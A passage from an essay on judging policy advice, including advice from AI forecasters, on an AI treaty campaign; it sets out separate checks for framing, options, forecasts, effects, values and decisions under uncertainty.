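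The forecast still limits how much the campaign can be worth. If the 1% already accounts for the campaign, the campaign cannot have added more than one percentage point, so its benefit is at most 10 units. At 2.2%, the limit is 22 units. A campaign that cost 15 units would certainly be a waste under the first forecast but might be worthwhile under the second. Scores would barely help anyone choose between the two forecasts, because if there is no treaty, the squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0005, a difference too small to notice in any tournament.

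The campaign might also have benefits that the forecast doesn't cover. Methods for inspecting data centres could be useful in a weaker agreement, or for checking that companies obey a licence at home. But the same money could support a different policy with a better chance of success. The low forecasts are therefore a good reason to ask how much each extra million dollars adds to the chance of a treaty and what else it could buy, but not a reason to give up automatically.

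### A separate check for each part of advice

Each of these mistakes comes from judging an adviser as a whole by one success or failure. A minister could instead check each part of the advice separately. Researchers have tried most of these checks in some form, though seldom on AI policy.

| Part of advice | Check | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Record the questions an adviser raises early, and later judge which of them mattered | Only in part; researchers have measured how much forecasters expect to learn from a question |
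| Options | Have experts rate the adviser's options without knowing whose they are | Researchers have had judges rate people's options in the laboratory, for problems such as campus parking |
| Forecasts of events | Score the adviser on questions about AI, against a simple trend line | Yes, in the 2022 tournament |
| Effects of actions | Ask for effects in a simulation, then replay it with and without the action | Yes, with people in FOCUS and with AI models in Freeciv |
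| Values | Rerun the advice with the user's own weights | In part, by giving language models different costs for each kind of mistake |
| Choice under uncertainty | Compare the adviser's stated probabilities with the recommendation | Yes, with language models on yes-or-no decisions |

The check on framing is the slowest, because it can take years to learn which questions mattered. The minister would also have to limit the number of questions, perhaps to ten, since an adviser who lists 200 will include some that matter. The adviser should get credit only for questions that the minister's own staff had not already raised. Testing an AI system on past policy failures would be quicker, but the failures must have happened after its training, or its training data might include the answers.

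Blind ratings of options can also work for human advisers if an official mixes the advisers' suggestions with some from staff and rewrites them all in the same style. The most valuable suggestions are highly rated ones that nobody else made. However, the ratings measure only how good an option looks on paper, and experts may favour familiar ideas. Including a few policies that other countries have already tried would help show whether the experts rate the successful ones higher.

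To check which values the advice reflects, the minister could ask for it twice, the second time with harm given half the weight. For an adviser who puts the chance of fast progress at 40%, this change should reverse the choice between a licence and no rule. If the recommendation stays the same, the adviser is probably using their own weights. If the 40% changes, the adviser has made a different mistake, because the weight given to harm doesn't affect how likely fast progress is. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested often made this mistake. With human advisers, the minister would have to put the two versions to different members of the same team.

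The last check takes almost no effort. Before anyone makes a forecast, advisers write down the probability at which they would change their recommendation. Supporters of the treaty could have done this before Alexander asked the two AI forecasters. If they had agreed to stop below 0.5%, both 1% and 2.2% would have been reasons to continue, and nobody would have needed to argue that the forecasters were unqualified to judge the question. If they had agreed on 3%, they would have had to explain what had changed their minds if they continued.
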